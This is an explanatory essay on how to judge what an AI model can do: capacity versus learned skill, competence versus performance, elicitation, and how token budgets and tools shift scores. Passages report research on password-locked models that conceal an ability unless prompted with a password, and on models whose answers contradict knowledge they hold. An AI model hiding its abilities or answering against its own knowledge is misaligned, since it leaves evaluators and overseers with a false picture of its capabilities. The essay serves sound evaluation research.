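# Capacity and learned skill in AI systems: how to judge what a model can do

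## What is meant by a capacity and by a learned skill in an AI system?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text so far. Developers, buyers and regulators usually find out what such a system can do by setting it a task and scoring the result. The score depends on the model, but also on the wording of the question, whether the model may write out its working, the software around it and its most recent training. "The model can do this" may mean that the system does the task dependably in ordinary use, which is a learned skill. Or it may mean only that the system could do the task, or come to do it, under suitable conditions, which is a capacity.

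An invented example shows how easily capacity and learned skill can differ. A developer asks a model for 3,748 × 2,916 and allows no working. The model returns 10,943,568, which begins and ends correctly but is wrong in the middle. The developer asks again and lets the model write out the steps, multiplying 3,748 by 6, 10, 900 and 2,000 and then adding the results. Now it returns 10,929,168, which is right, and it does as well on most other four-digit products. The developer later trains the model further on insurance letters, and it gets the same products wrong again, with or without working. Finally, the developer puts three solved multiplications before the question as reminders, and the model gets the products right again.

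Could the model multiply four-digit numbers at the start? On the first test, no. But nothing inside the model changed between the first test and the second, so whatever produced the right answer was there already, and the "no" was really a finding about answering at once. The insurance letters did change the model. Somebody who tested it only then would report that it cannot multiply or, knowing its history, that it had lost the ability. The reminders make both reports doubtful, since three examples are very few to learn long multiplication from, and it seems likelier that they steered the model back to a procedure it still had. (Had the developer given the reminders as another round of training, the case would be murkier, because training changes the model and might have taught it afresh.)

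The difference matters because a single test result can mislead. A model may fail a test even though someone else could get it to succeed with a better prompt, or it may pass only under conditions that ordinary users never reproduce.

### How a model is trained and used

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into a prediction of what follows. Large models have billions of weights, and some have over a trillion. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual order of training in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. It begins with pretraining on a very large body of text. For each token (a word or a piece of one) in the text, pretraining adjusts the weights to make that token more probable given the tokens before it. Formally, pretraining maximizes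 the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), where uᵢ is the token being predicted, k is the number of earlier tokens in view and Θ is the weights.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is generally not yet suited to practical work. Post-training is all the training that follows. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as instructions paired with good replies. Other methods reward the model for answers that people prefer or that an automatic check finds correct. According to the textbook, pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while fine-tuning typically takes minutes to hours. Training on the insurance letters in the example is fine-tuning.

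When a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, while the prompt, the text that goes into the model, varies. Van Duijn and colleagues write the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless it is included in the next prompt. Chatbots seem to remember a conversation because the software includes the earlier turns in each new prompt, out of the user's sight. A prompt can also contain worked examples, as the developer's reminders did, which change the model's answers without changing its weights.

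The same prompt can produce different answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one. This procedure may be deterministic or random (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, *Large Language Models*, 2026). A deterministic procedure might always pick the most likely token. A random one samples according to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks a less likely token, and the rest of the answer then depends on that token.

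This choice can decide whether a model seems able to multiply. In an experiment in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models trained on multiplication problems, some with the steps of the school method and the rest with only the answer. When a small share of the problems included steps, accuracy stayed near 0% if the most likely token was always chosen. With random sampling, accuracy in some runs jumped to roughly the share of problems with steps. Later training by reward raised accuracy with the most likely token from about zero to 100%, for instance when a tenth or a quarter of the problems had included steps. The paper describes the ability as almost absent before the reward training, which is correct by the measure it uses, accuracy with the most likely token. A tester who drew twenty random answers per problem in one of the runs where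 sampling raised accuracy would probably have seen some correct answers and called the ability present but unreliable.

Most people use a model only through a harness, the software that builds its prompts, calls tools for it, keeps track of earlier results and calls it again until the task is finished. A system whose harness includes a calculator can multiply correctly even if the model's weights alone can't. So a claim that an AI can multiply must specify whether it refers to the weights or the whole system.

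### Three levels of "can"

Aristotle observed in *On the Soul* that "can" has levels. He distinguishes three senses in which someone is "a knower", using grammar as his example. A person who has never studied grammar is a knower because human beings can acquire knowledge. A person who has studied it is a knower because he can use that knowledge when he likes, if nothing outside prevents him. A person who is now recognizing a particular letter A is a knower in the fullest sense.

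Aristotle treats the steps between these levels as different kinds of change. Learning alters the learner, who passes repeatedly from one state to its opposite under instruction. Using what one has learned either does not alter a person or alters them in a different sense. Aristotle thinks it would be absurd to say that a builder is altered by building a house. He also complains that the two stages of potentiality have no separate names. Writers on AI have a similar problem, because "capability", the usual word for an ability in evaluation papers, can refer to either stage.

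The untaught human corresponds to a model's learning capacity, which is how efficiently it acquires skills it does not yet have. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on this efficiency. The person who knows grammar but is not using it corresponds to latent ability, which is what the present weights can already produce under some prompt, sampling method or set of tools, but not by default. The person reading the letter corresponds to present performance, which is the output of one particular run. Because "capacity" covers both learning capacity and latent ability, there is reason to ask which one a writer means.

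A model's weights can contain an ability that does not show if that ability consists of smaller ones the model has no room to combine. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) considers a model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by ten, and addition, and never on a problem like 7 × 26. If the model is allowed to write out intermediate steps and breaks the problem up in the right way, it can calculate 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, and 7 × 6 = 42, then add 140 and 42 to get 182, using only what it has learned. If it must answer directly, it may need to have learned the whole table of one-digit by two-digit products, which was not in its training.

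The effect is large in practice too. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the 2022 experiments that introduced the method, in which accuracy on a set of school word problems rose from 16% to 47% when the examples in the prompt included worked steps. Models of that time scored low, but the point still holds that changing the prompt can raise accuracy without further training.

Learning capacity is harder to observe, because a model may fail to learn something because of how it was trained. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained very small two-layer networks to multiply two four-digit numbers. With ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, accuracy stayed below 1%, and a twelve-layer network did no better. They then trained a two-layer network on examples that included the written steps, removing a few more steps each round until only the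 question and answer remained. That network reached 100% accuracy without writing any steps.

Bai and colleagues traced the failure to the middle digits. The last digit of 3,748 × 2,916 needs one small product, 8 × 6 = 48, which gives 8 and carries 4. The fourth digit from the right needs four products (3 × 6, 7 × 1, 4 × 9 and 8 × 2, which sum to 77) and a carry of 12 that depends on six more. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, digit k of the answer is the last digit of the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from the digits before it. Networks given ordinary training soon got the outer digits right, then stalled without connecting the middle digits to all the digits they depend on. Adding a training signal that made the network predict the running sum also solved the problem, with no written steps at any point.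 Somebody who had tried only ordinary fine-tuning would have concluded that such networks cannot learn multiplication. The result concerns tiny networks and doesn't establish what today's large models cannot do. Bai and colleagues note that some recent commercial models do solve such problems, possibly with the help of tools.

Aristotle's comparison does not fully fit AI models. His grammarian can use his knowledge at will, but a model produces nothing until it receives a prompt, and which of its abilities then appears depends a good deal on what the prompt contains. Aristotle's account of the senses fits better. He says that a person can think about grammar whenever he wishes but can see only when there is something to see.

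The other difficulty is that a model's weights do not change between uses. This fits the comparison with the builder in one way, since multiplying changes the model even less than building changes the builder. But a person who is reminded of a rule usually remembers it for a while, whereas a model that multiplied correctly after three examples begins the next conversation exactly as it began the last one. A prompt can produce something that looks like learning but leaves no trace in the weights. Aristotle had no category for this, and it is not obvious whether to call it teaching or reminding.

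### Where a learned skill belongs

A system has a learned skill when it performs a task in ordinary use, as a result of training, at a stated rate of success. On Aristotle's scale, a learned skill corresponds to the person who has studied grammar, provided the system routinely uses what it has learned. A latent ability is at the same stage, but the system needs special help to use it.

The rate belongs in the definition because arithmetic by language models has often been inconsistent. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which accuracy fell quickly as the numbers grew longer and required more carries. In those studies, a small change to the numbers could also turn a right answer into a wrong one, even without random sampling. One correct product is therefore weak evidence that a model can multiply. Others can check a more specific claim, such as that the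 model got 97 of 100 random four-digit products right with one attempt at each.

They can check it only if they know the rest of the set-up. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) identifies a system under test by its name and version, details of its architecture where available, and whether it is the foundation model or a fine-tuned variant. It lists the background conditions separately, including the interface, the sampling settings, the tools and the budget of tokens or queries. In the definition of a learned skill, "ordinary use" means the set of these conditions that users actually have.

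In the invented example, before the insurance letters, the model had the learned skill of multiplying with written steps, as long as its ordinary users let it write them. It had not shown that it could multiply without them. Whether it could learn to do so depends on its learning capacity and, judging by the two-layer networks, on how someone teaches it. After the letters, multiplying with written steps was a latent ability, which three examples in the prompt were enough to bring out.

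Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that write a correct algorithm for a problem and then fail to carry it out. They give three possible explanations for a similar gap in tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The model may lack the capacity, it may have the capacity but not use it unprompted, or it may represent the relevant facts internally but have no connection between those representations and its choice of action. Prompts that spell out the reasoning often help, which favours the second explanation. Linguists and psychologists make a related distinction between competence and performance.

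### Storage capacity and propensity

Storage capacity, the amount of information a network's parameters can hold, is different from capacity in the sense used so far. A network with random weights has storage capacity but can do nothing useful. Similarly, the two-layer network that stayed below 1% had as many layers and attention heads as the one that reached 100%. A network needs enough storage capacity to learn a skill, but having enough does not show that it has learned the skill.

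Propensity is easier to confuse with ability because both affect the same scores. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of one model, distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from how it may behave while completing them. One propensity it examines is a lapse of honesty, in which a model's output contradicts knowledge stored in its parameters. A tester who sees only the false answer would naturally assume that the model lacks that knowledge.

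Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the contrast between ability and propensity mathematically. For an ability they use a standard model from psychological testing, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where P is the chance of success, θ the system's level of ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the sharpness of the change from failure to success. The chance is one half when θ = b and rises with θ. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only when the tendency lies within a band, neither too weak nor too strong. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, with average payoffs of $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, so both choose badly even if they can do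 the arithmetic. If the upper edge of the band moves to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested six families of models on questions easy enough that lack of ability should rarely cause a failure. They shifted the models' propensities in either direction and measured the effect on the answers. Ability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. In the multiplication example, a model with a strong propensity to keep its replies short will skip the working on 3,748 × 2,916 and get the product wrong, so it will score the same as a model that cannot multiply under any conditions.

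## When does a success or a failure show what a model can do?

A right answer can mislead testers about a model's ability as easily as a wrong one. A model may get 3,748 × 2,916 right only because that product appeared in its training text, and then fail on 3,749 × 2,916. Before drawing a conclusion about ability from a score, a tester has to consider what else could have produced it.

### Competence and performance

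In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (what speakers know about their language) from performance (what they do with it on a given occasion). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to AI systems, mainly those that classify images. His first examples are native English speakers who occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday" and struggle with "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". They know the grammar, but their attention slips or their working memory runs out. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

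Psychologists try to tell whether a failure comes from missing knowledge or from some other obstacle by removing the obstacle they suspect. Babies who drop their toys, for example, may not know that unsupported objects fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed infants puppet shows, which they only had to watch. The infants looked longer at objects that floated than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them.

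The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not start speaking English, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. A research project therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who grew up with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax. This is much better evidence of a missing ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak, because the vocal tract cannot explain it.

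Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should be "species-fair". People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while an image classifier may receive a picture that is equally sharp everywhere. The classifier often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can usually answer freely. Either difference could make them respond differently to the same photograph even if their underlying competence were similar.

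Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without referring to what a system "knows", since that word may seem to assume too much about a language model. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Competence in this sense includes latent abilities as well as learned skills, but not the capacity to learn, because it concerns what the system can compute as it is now.

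A student can do well on a test by cheating, or do badly by panicking despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers often consider whether a language model succeeded without the competence being tested, but rarely whether it failed despite having that competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related bias called "anthropofabulation", which is scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

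### When a failure has another cause

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factors" for influences that lower performance but aren't part of the competence being tested. One kind is an incidental demand of the task. In a 2024 study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, Hu and Frank tested whether language models track agreement between subject and verb. They asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and separately compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. The probability comparison often gave better results. Answering the question requires a model to make an explicit judgement about grammar, which is separate from tracking agreement.

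A comparison between models and people can also mislead if the test demands more of one than the other. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on agreement in deeply nested sentences. Lampinen later pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

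A limit on computation can also hide competence. The familiar example is that models do better when they can write out their working, but one experimental model shows the effect without any writing. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the tester chooses before it answers. In one test item, somebody put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and had to buy larger jars because "the ____ were too big". The model gave "jars" the higher probability after a few repetitions, but with the same weights and more repetitions, it gave the higher probability to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

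Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The networks first memorized the training examples and then developed a general method. They still did badly on new examples because the memorized answers interfered with the general method. Their scores improved only after further training removed the memorized answers.

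Not every failure should be excused, and a dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to decide which ones should. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models do poorly without a tool.

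Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in the system's normal successes. This criterion is sensible, but applying it requires knowing which parts those are. A critic could also reply that keeping track of positions is part of reasoning about sequences, not an auxiliary demand. A tester can at least check whether trouble with positions explains the failure, by supplying the positions and seeing whether the model's performance on the analogies recovers.

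*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, turns this kind of check into a measurement. For a task X with known prerequisites, it defines Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a)), the chance of success when the tester puts the prerequisites into state a. The tester can leave them to the model, supply them correctly or supply them wrongly. For 3,748 × 2,916, the prerequisites of the final addition are the partial products 22,488, 37,480, 3,373,200 and 7,496,000. If a model gets the total right only when the tester supplies these, it can add but goes wrong in the smaller multiplications. Replacing 22,488 with a false figure would show how easily a wrong partial product misleads the model. The method can isolate only the prerequisites that the tester has listed.

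In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) judge how much a failure should lower confidence that a model has an ability by looking for the best explanation. A model with a general ability should succeed on every type of task for which that ability is enough. If it fails on one, the ability becomes a worse explanation of its earlier successes, unless something else explains the failure at least as well. Their example is the difficulty language models have had in counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so Grzankowski and colleagues compare the failure to a limit of perception. That explanation predicts that the model will do better if it receives the letters one at a time, and it deserves much more weight than an excuse that makes no such prediction.

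### When a success has another cause

People can also be too quick to discount a success. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from a human. If a network has learned a general algorithm for addition, it can add, however strange the algorithm looks. Relying on a giant table of memorized sums would count against it, because a table doesn't help with sums it doesn't contain.

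In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to define exactly when a model has an ability. They first distinguish the question put to a model from the text the model receives. For two-digit addition, a question is a pair of numbers such as (23, 34), and success means giving their sum. A prompting strategy is a rule that turns the pair into text, such as "What is 23 + 34?" They define the model as its weights and architecture and treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompting strategy and the method for picking each token. Their definition has to meet three requirements.

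The first is reliability: other things being equal, the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, with equal probability for each token in its vocabulary. Any text that a language model can write, UNIFORM could also write, including a correct answer to any question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular three-token answer about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Hardly any claim about what UNIFORM can do is worth making, so the mere possibility of a right answer cannot be enough for ability. (Scores that credit a model if any one of many attempts succeeds need watching for the same reason.)

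The second requirement is that the definition separate having an ability from showing it. Whether a model has an ability should not depend on how the tester words the prompt.

The third, which Harding and Sharadin call non-coincidence, is that accidental successes should not count. In their example, a man called Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries. He might have seen the vases before and memorized the labels, or he might be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Researchers have found both problems in language models. McCoy and colleagues showed that BERT, an early language model, got much of its high score on tests of logical inference from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely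 memorized a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so a high score on that set would be little evidence that it can reason about causes.

Harding and Sharadin think that most researchers implicitly hold what philosophers call the orthodox analysis. Applied to AI, this means that a model can do a task if it reliably does the task under at least some background conditions. The analysis meets the first two requirements, because a lucky guess isn't reliable and a model that fails under one prompt might still succeed under another.

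It does not meet the third. Suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model replies "57". The answer is correct, but the model has only followed the instruction. One correct answer is not reliable success, but a tester can easily do the same for other sums. A prompting strategy may be any rule that turns questions into text, so it could work out each sum beforehand and put the answer in the instruction. A model that can copy a number would then get every addition right, and the orthodox analysis would count it as able to add.

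### "It would succeed if it tried"

Philosophers have long explained a person's ability to do something by saying that she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to models. On their analysis, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across questions when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing the task. They call output explained this way "trying" for convenience and say that their analysis doesn't depend on whether the word is accurate.

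To find out whether an output counts as trying, they suggest making small changes to the input. The output should change when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and it should stay the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. Here is how three prompts that all produce "57" would be expected to fare:

| Prompt | Output after changing 23 to 24 | Output after changing "+" to "plus" | Trying to add? |
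|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | No |
| Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60. What is 23 + 34? | Some number between 50 and 60 | Some number between 50 and 60 | No |

The tester has to change the sum and leave the rest of the prompt alone. If the tester also changed the trick strategy's instruction to "output 58", a model could copy the answer and appear to add. The tester can also check for copying directly. Changing the 57 in the second prompt to 61 should change the reply to 61, which would happen if the model is copying but not if it is adding.

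A wrong output can still count as trying, which is why failures can count against an ability. For example, if a model wrongly answers 56 to the plain question, answers 57 when 23 becomes 24, and still answers 56 when the wording changes, it is trying to add and failing.

Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into a protocol:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and prepare many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and run all the questions under each.
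3. Apply a test for trying, fixed in advance, to every output, and throw away the outputs that fail it.
4. Look at the success rate among the outputs that remain. If it is reliably high under at least one set of conditions, the model can do the task. If it is high under none, the model cannot.

The protocol offers an explanation of why different prompts help. Worked examples in a prompt may get a model to attempt the intended task instead of another one. Asking the model to write out its steps makes it more likely to succeed at the task it was already attempting.

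### Ability as a latent property

Psychological testing offers a different approach, one that doesn't refer to trying. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe an ability as a latent property, meaning one that nobody observes directly. Their formula for the chance of success relates a system's ability θ to a task's difficulty b. Analysts infer the ability from the pattern of successes and failures, and the inference is good if it explains those results and predicts new ones.

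An average score predicts poorly because it depends on the mix of easy and hard questions in the test. The usual statistical method estimates abilities and difficulties together from the results of many test takers, so a system's ability estimate depends partly on who else took the test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build on a newer method by Zhou and colleagues. That method uses a language model to rate each question's demands on a written scale, then measures how a system's success rate changes as the demands rise. The resulting profile can predict performance on questions outside the original test. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes a similar view and defines an ability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of questions that share the same conditions. Questions from one benchmark may belong to several such groups.

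The trying account and the latent-property account can lead to different conclusions from the same results. Suppose a tester gives a model 200 four-digit multiplications of equal difficulty. The model answers 20, all correctly, and responds to the other 180 by suggesting a calculator. The tester can't find a prompt that changes these proportions. The calculator reply stays the same when the numbers change, so those 180 outputs fail the test for trying and the tester excludes them. The model succeeded on all 20 of its attempts, so on Harding and Sharadin's analysis it can multiply.

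The latent-property account, fitted to the same results, gives a success rate of 10%. If the sharpness a in the formula is 1, then θ − b = ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2, which puts the model's ability well below the difficulty of the task. The 10% rate is the better forecast of what the next user will get. The 20 correct answers are more relevant to someone who wants to know what the weights could produce if the calculator replies stopped.

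Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could reply that the calculator habit is a propensity and should be measured separately. They criticize existing tests of propensity for mixing it up with ability and with refusals. Separating propensity from ability would bring the accounts closer together, but someone would still have to judge whether the 180 replies show reluctance or inability, which is much the same as judging whether the model tried.

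Memorization can also mislead an analyst who uses the latent-property account. Short multiplications probably appear in training text far more often than long ones, so a model that had memorized the most frequent examples would do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, just as a model with moderate ability would. If the model had instead memorized a random scatter of answers, it would do as well on hard questions as on easy ones, and the analyst would notice the odd pattern.

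Tasks that seem closely related may not all depend on a single property. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared how well 14 language models produced appropriate language with how well they judged it, using the same underlying items. For example, a good reply to "How old is the current king of France?" points out that France has no king. Many of the models were considerably better at judging than at producing, and a correct judgement on an item did not reliably predict a correct production on it. The gap was especially large for questions with false assumptions, but the comparison there was uneven because the judging prompt spelled out the false assumption, whereas a model writing its own reply had to notice it. Noticing it could be part of the ability or an auxiliary demand, depending on what the tester wants to measure.

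### Where the test for trying runs out

Suppose a model chooses which questions to answer and gets all 20 of them right. This is fairly strong evidence if the 20 questions were typical, because a model with a true success rate of 86% would manage it only about one time in twenty. But if the model answered 2,000 × 3,000 and declined 3,748 × 2,916, its perfect record is little evidence of how well it multiplies ordinary four-digit numbers. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries to answer only a narrow range of questions, but they set no limit on how many outputs a tester may discard. A reader needs to see the number of discarded outputs next to the success rate.

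The test for trying may also discard genuine attempts. Read strictly, it requires the answer to stay exactly the same when the wording changes. A model that is bad at multiplying might give 10,943,568 for 3,748 × 2,916 and 10,913,568 when the prompt asks for "the product of" the same numbers. Both answers have the right outer digits, so the model seems to be attempting the multiplication and getting the middle digits wrong. The strict test would still count this as not trying, because the answer changed. Correct answers are likely to be more stable than mistakes, so a strict tester would discard mistakes more often and could make a poor multiplier look good. Random sampling makes this worse, because the answer can then change even if the prompt doesn't. A looser test that only required answers to stay close to the true product would avoid some of this, but the tester would have to decide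 how close they must be.

Harding and Sharadin present the test as one option among several and acknowledge other gaps. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. They also consider a model trained so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt could get it to try to produce any. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of this model, even though it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. They are not sure the sentence has a definite truth value when "trying" means so little.

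Philosophers know the same problem from human cases. For example, a woman may dance well except when she tries to, because nerves then make her flail about. One fix is to require that some action available to her would result in her dancing. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. Availability then comes in degrees, so the definition needs another threshold.

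Behavioural tests cannot answer every question about what a model can do. Consider a network that has memorized all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers and recognizes them however the question is worded. It passes the test for trying and always succeeds. Millière and Rathkopf would deny that it is competent at addition, but in a similar case Harding and Sharadin accept that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorized every Ming vase in existence. Much of the disagreement goes away if the claim specifies a range, since the network can give the sum of any two two-digit numbers but would fail on three-digit numbers. Within its range, though, no question could distinguish it from a network that calculates.

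Researchers have to look inside a network to find out which kind it is. If they find a relevant feature, they also need to alter it and see whether the answers change, because, as Millière and Rathkopf warn, a network can contain a feature that contributes little to what it does. Looking inside the modular addition networks gave a different answer from testing them from outside. For part of their training, they contained a general method for addition but still did badly on new sums. Millière and Rathkopf hold that the networks were competent and that interference hid their competence. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the networks could not yet add if no background conditions would have let the method produce correct answers.

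## How much does the way of testing change the result?

A tester who suspects a failure has another cause can change the test and see whether the score rises. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under default testing and its score under the best elicitation known. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists methods including better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticize each other's work. Unlike these methods, fine-tuning a model on the task changes its weights, though sometimes very little.

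### Wording and worked examples

Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, but it can change the probability of every token in the answer. Worked examples also show the model what form the answer should take, which a question alone may leave unclear.

Testers rarely know how much of an ability a prompt has brought out, because they don't know the ability's full extent. Researchers can address this by hiding an ability on purpose. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained models to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. Prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability when it had been hidden with the paper's new training method. In an online discussion of the paper, another researcher reported that worked examples did not improve a password-locked mathematics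 model at all, perhaps because it had been trained for longer.

An ability that has been deliberately locked may be harder to elicit than one that is hidden in an ordinary model, so these experiments are better evidence about the methods than about the usual size of the elicitation gap. They do show that failing to find a prompt that works is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

### Room to reason and a larger budget

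A model that writes out its working can build on the steps it has already written. If it is allowed to write enough, it can also check those steps, find a mistake and start again. Testers nearly always limit how much a model can write, and that limit can determine its score.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of letting models use far more tokens than usual. They tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs they were told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that it had been saved. The gains below are averages over the six models and both kinds of run.

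| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
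| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so they could spend the extra tokens only on reasoning and further answers. The gain there was 8.3 points even without feedback on whether an answer was right. The FrontierMath figure is less reliable because it rests on only 12 problems, and its variation was about as large as the figure itself.

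Scores on the two software benchmarks changed little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. In *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench scores hardly changed even though that benchmark started from a very small budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

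For all these scores, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The lower rates are the relevant ones for someone who has to act on a single answer.

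A model's score on hacking tasks depends heavily on how many tokens it can use. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on AISI's private set of tasks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve roughly another 8% of the tasks. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so a steady rise in the score takes exponentially more tokens. An average run at the full budget still cost only about $10, and every run cost less than $60, which many attackers could afford.

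A cap on tokens especially distorts a popular measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a cap stops the longest tasks first. At a success rate of 80%, the time horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in time horizon among models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so the apparent pace of progress depends partly on the tester's token budget.

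If a score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do with that set-up. A score that has stopped rising is harder to interpret. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, both the oldest and the newest of five models stopped improving within 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think the oldest had reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had already completed most of the steps. A score can also stop rising because the software summarizes earlier work badly or cuts off a slow run, in which case a better set-up would raise it.

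METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says that a raw score is good enough when more spending would hardly change it, but that otherwise the measure has to take spending into account (METR, 2026). In a 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown likewise proposes replacing single numbers with curves of performance against computation.

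### Tools and the harness

Tools can raise a model's score without changing the model, as a calculator does for long multiplication. The rest of the harness also affects the score, because it controls what the model sees, what it can do next and when the attempt ends.

For example, letting a model answer more than once can raise its score. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the gain over the first answer ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. The higher figure is reasonable when such feedback is available, as it often is to an attacker, who can see at once whether a break-in has worked. It is too high when a person asks a hard question, because they usually don't know the answer and so can't provide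 the feedback.

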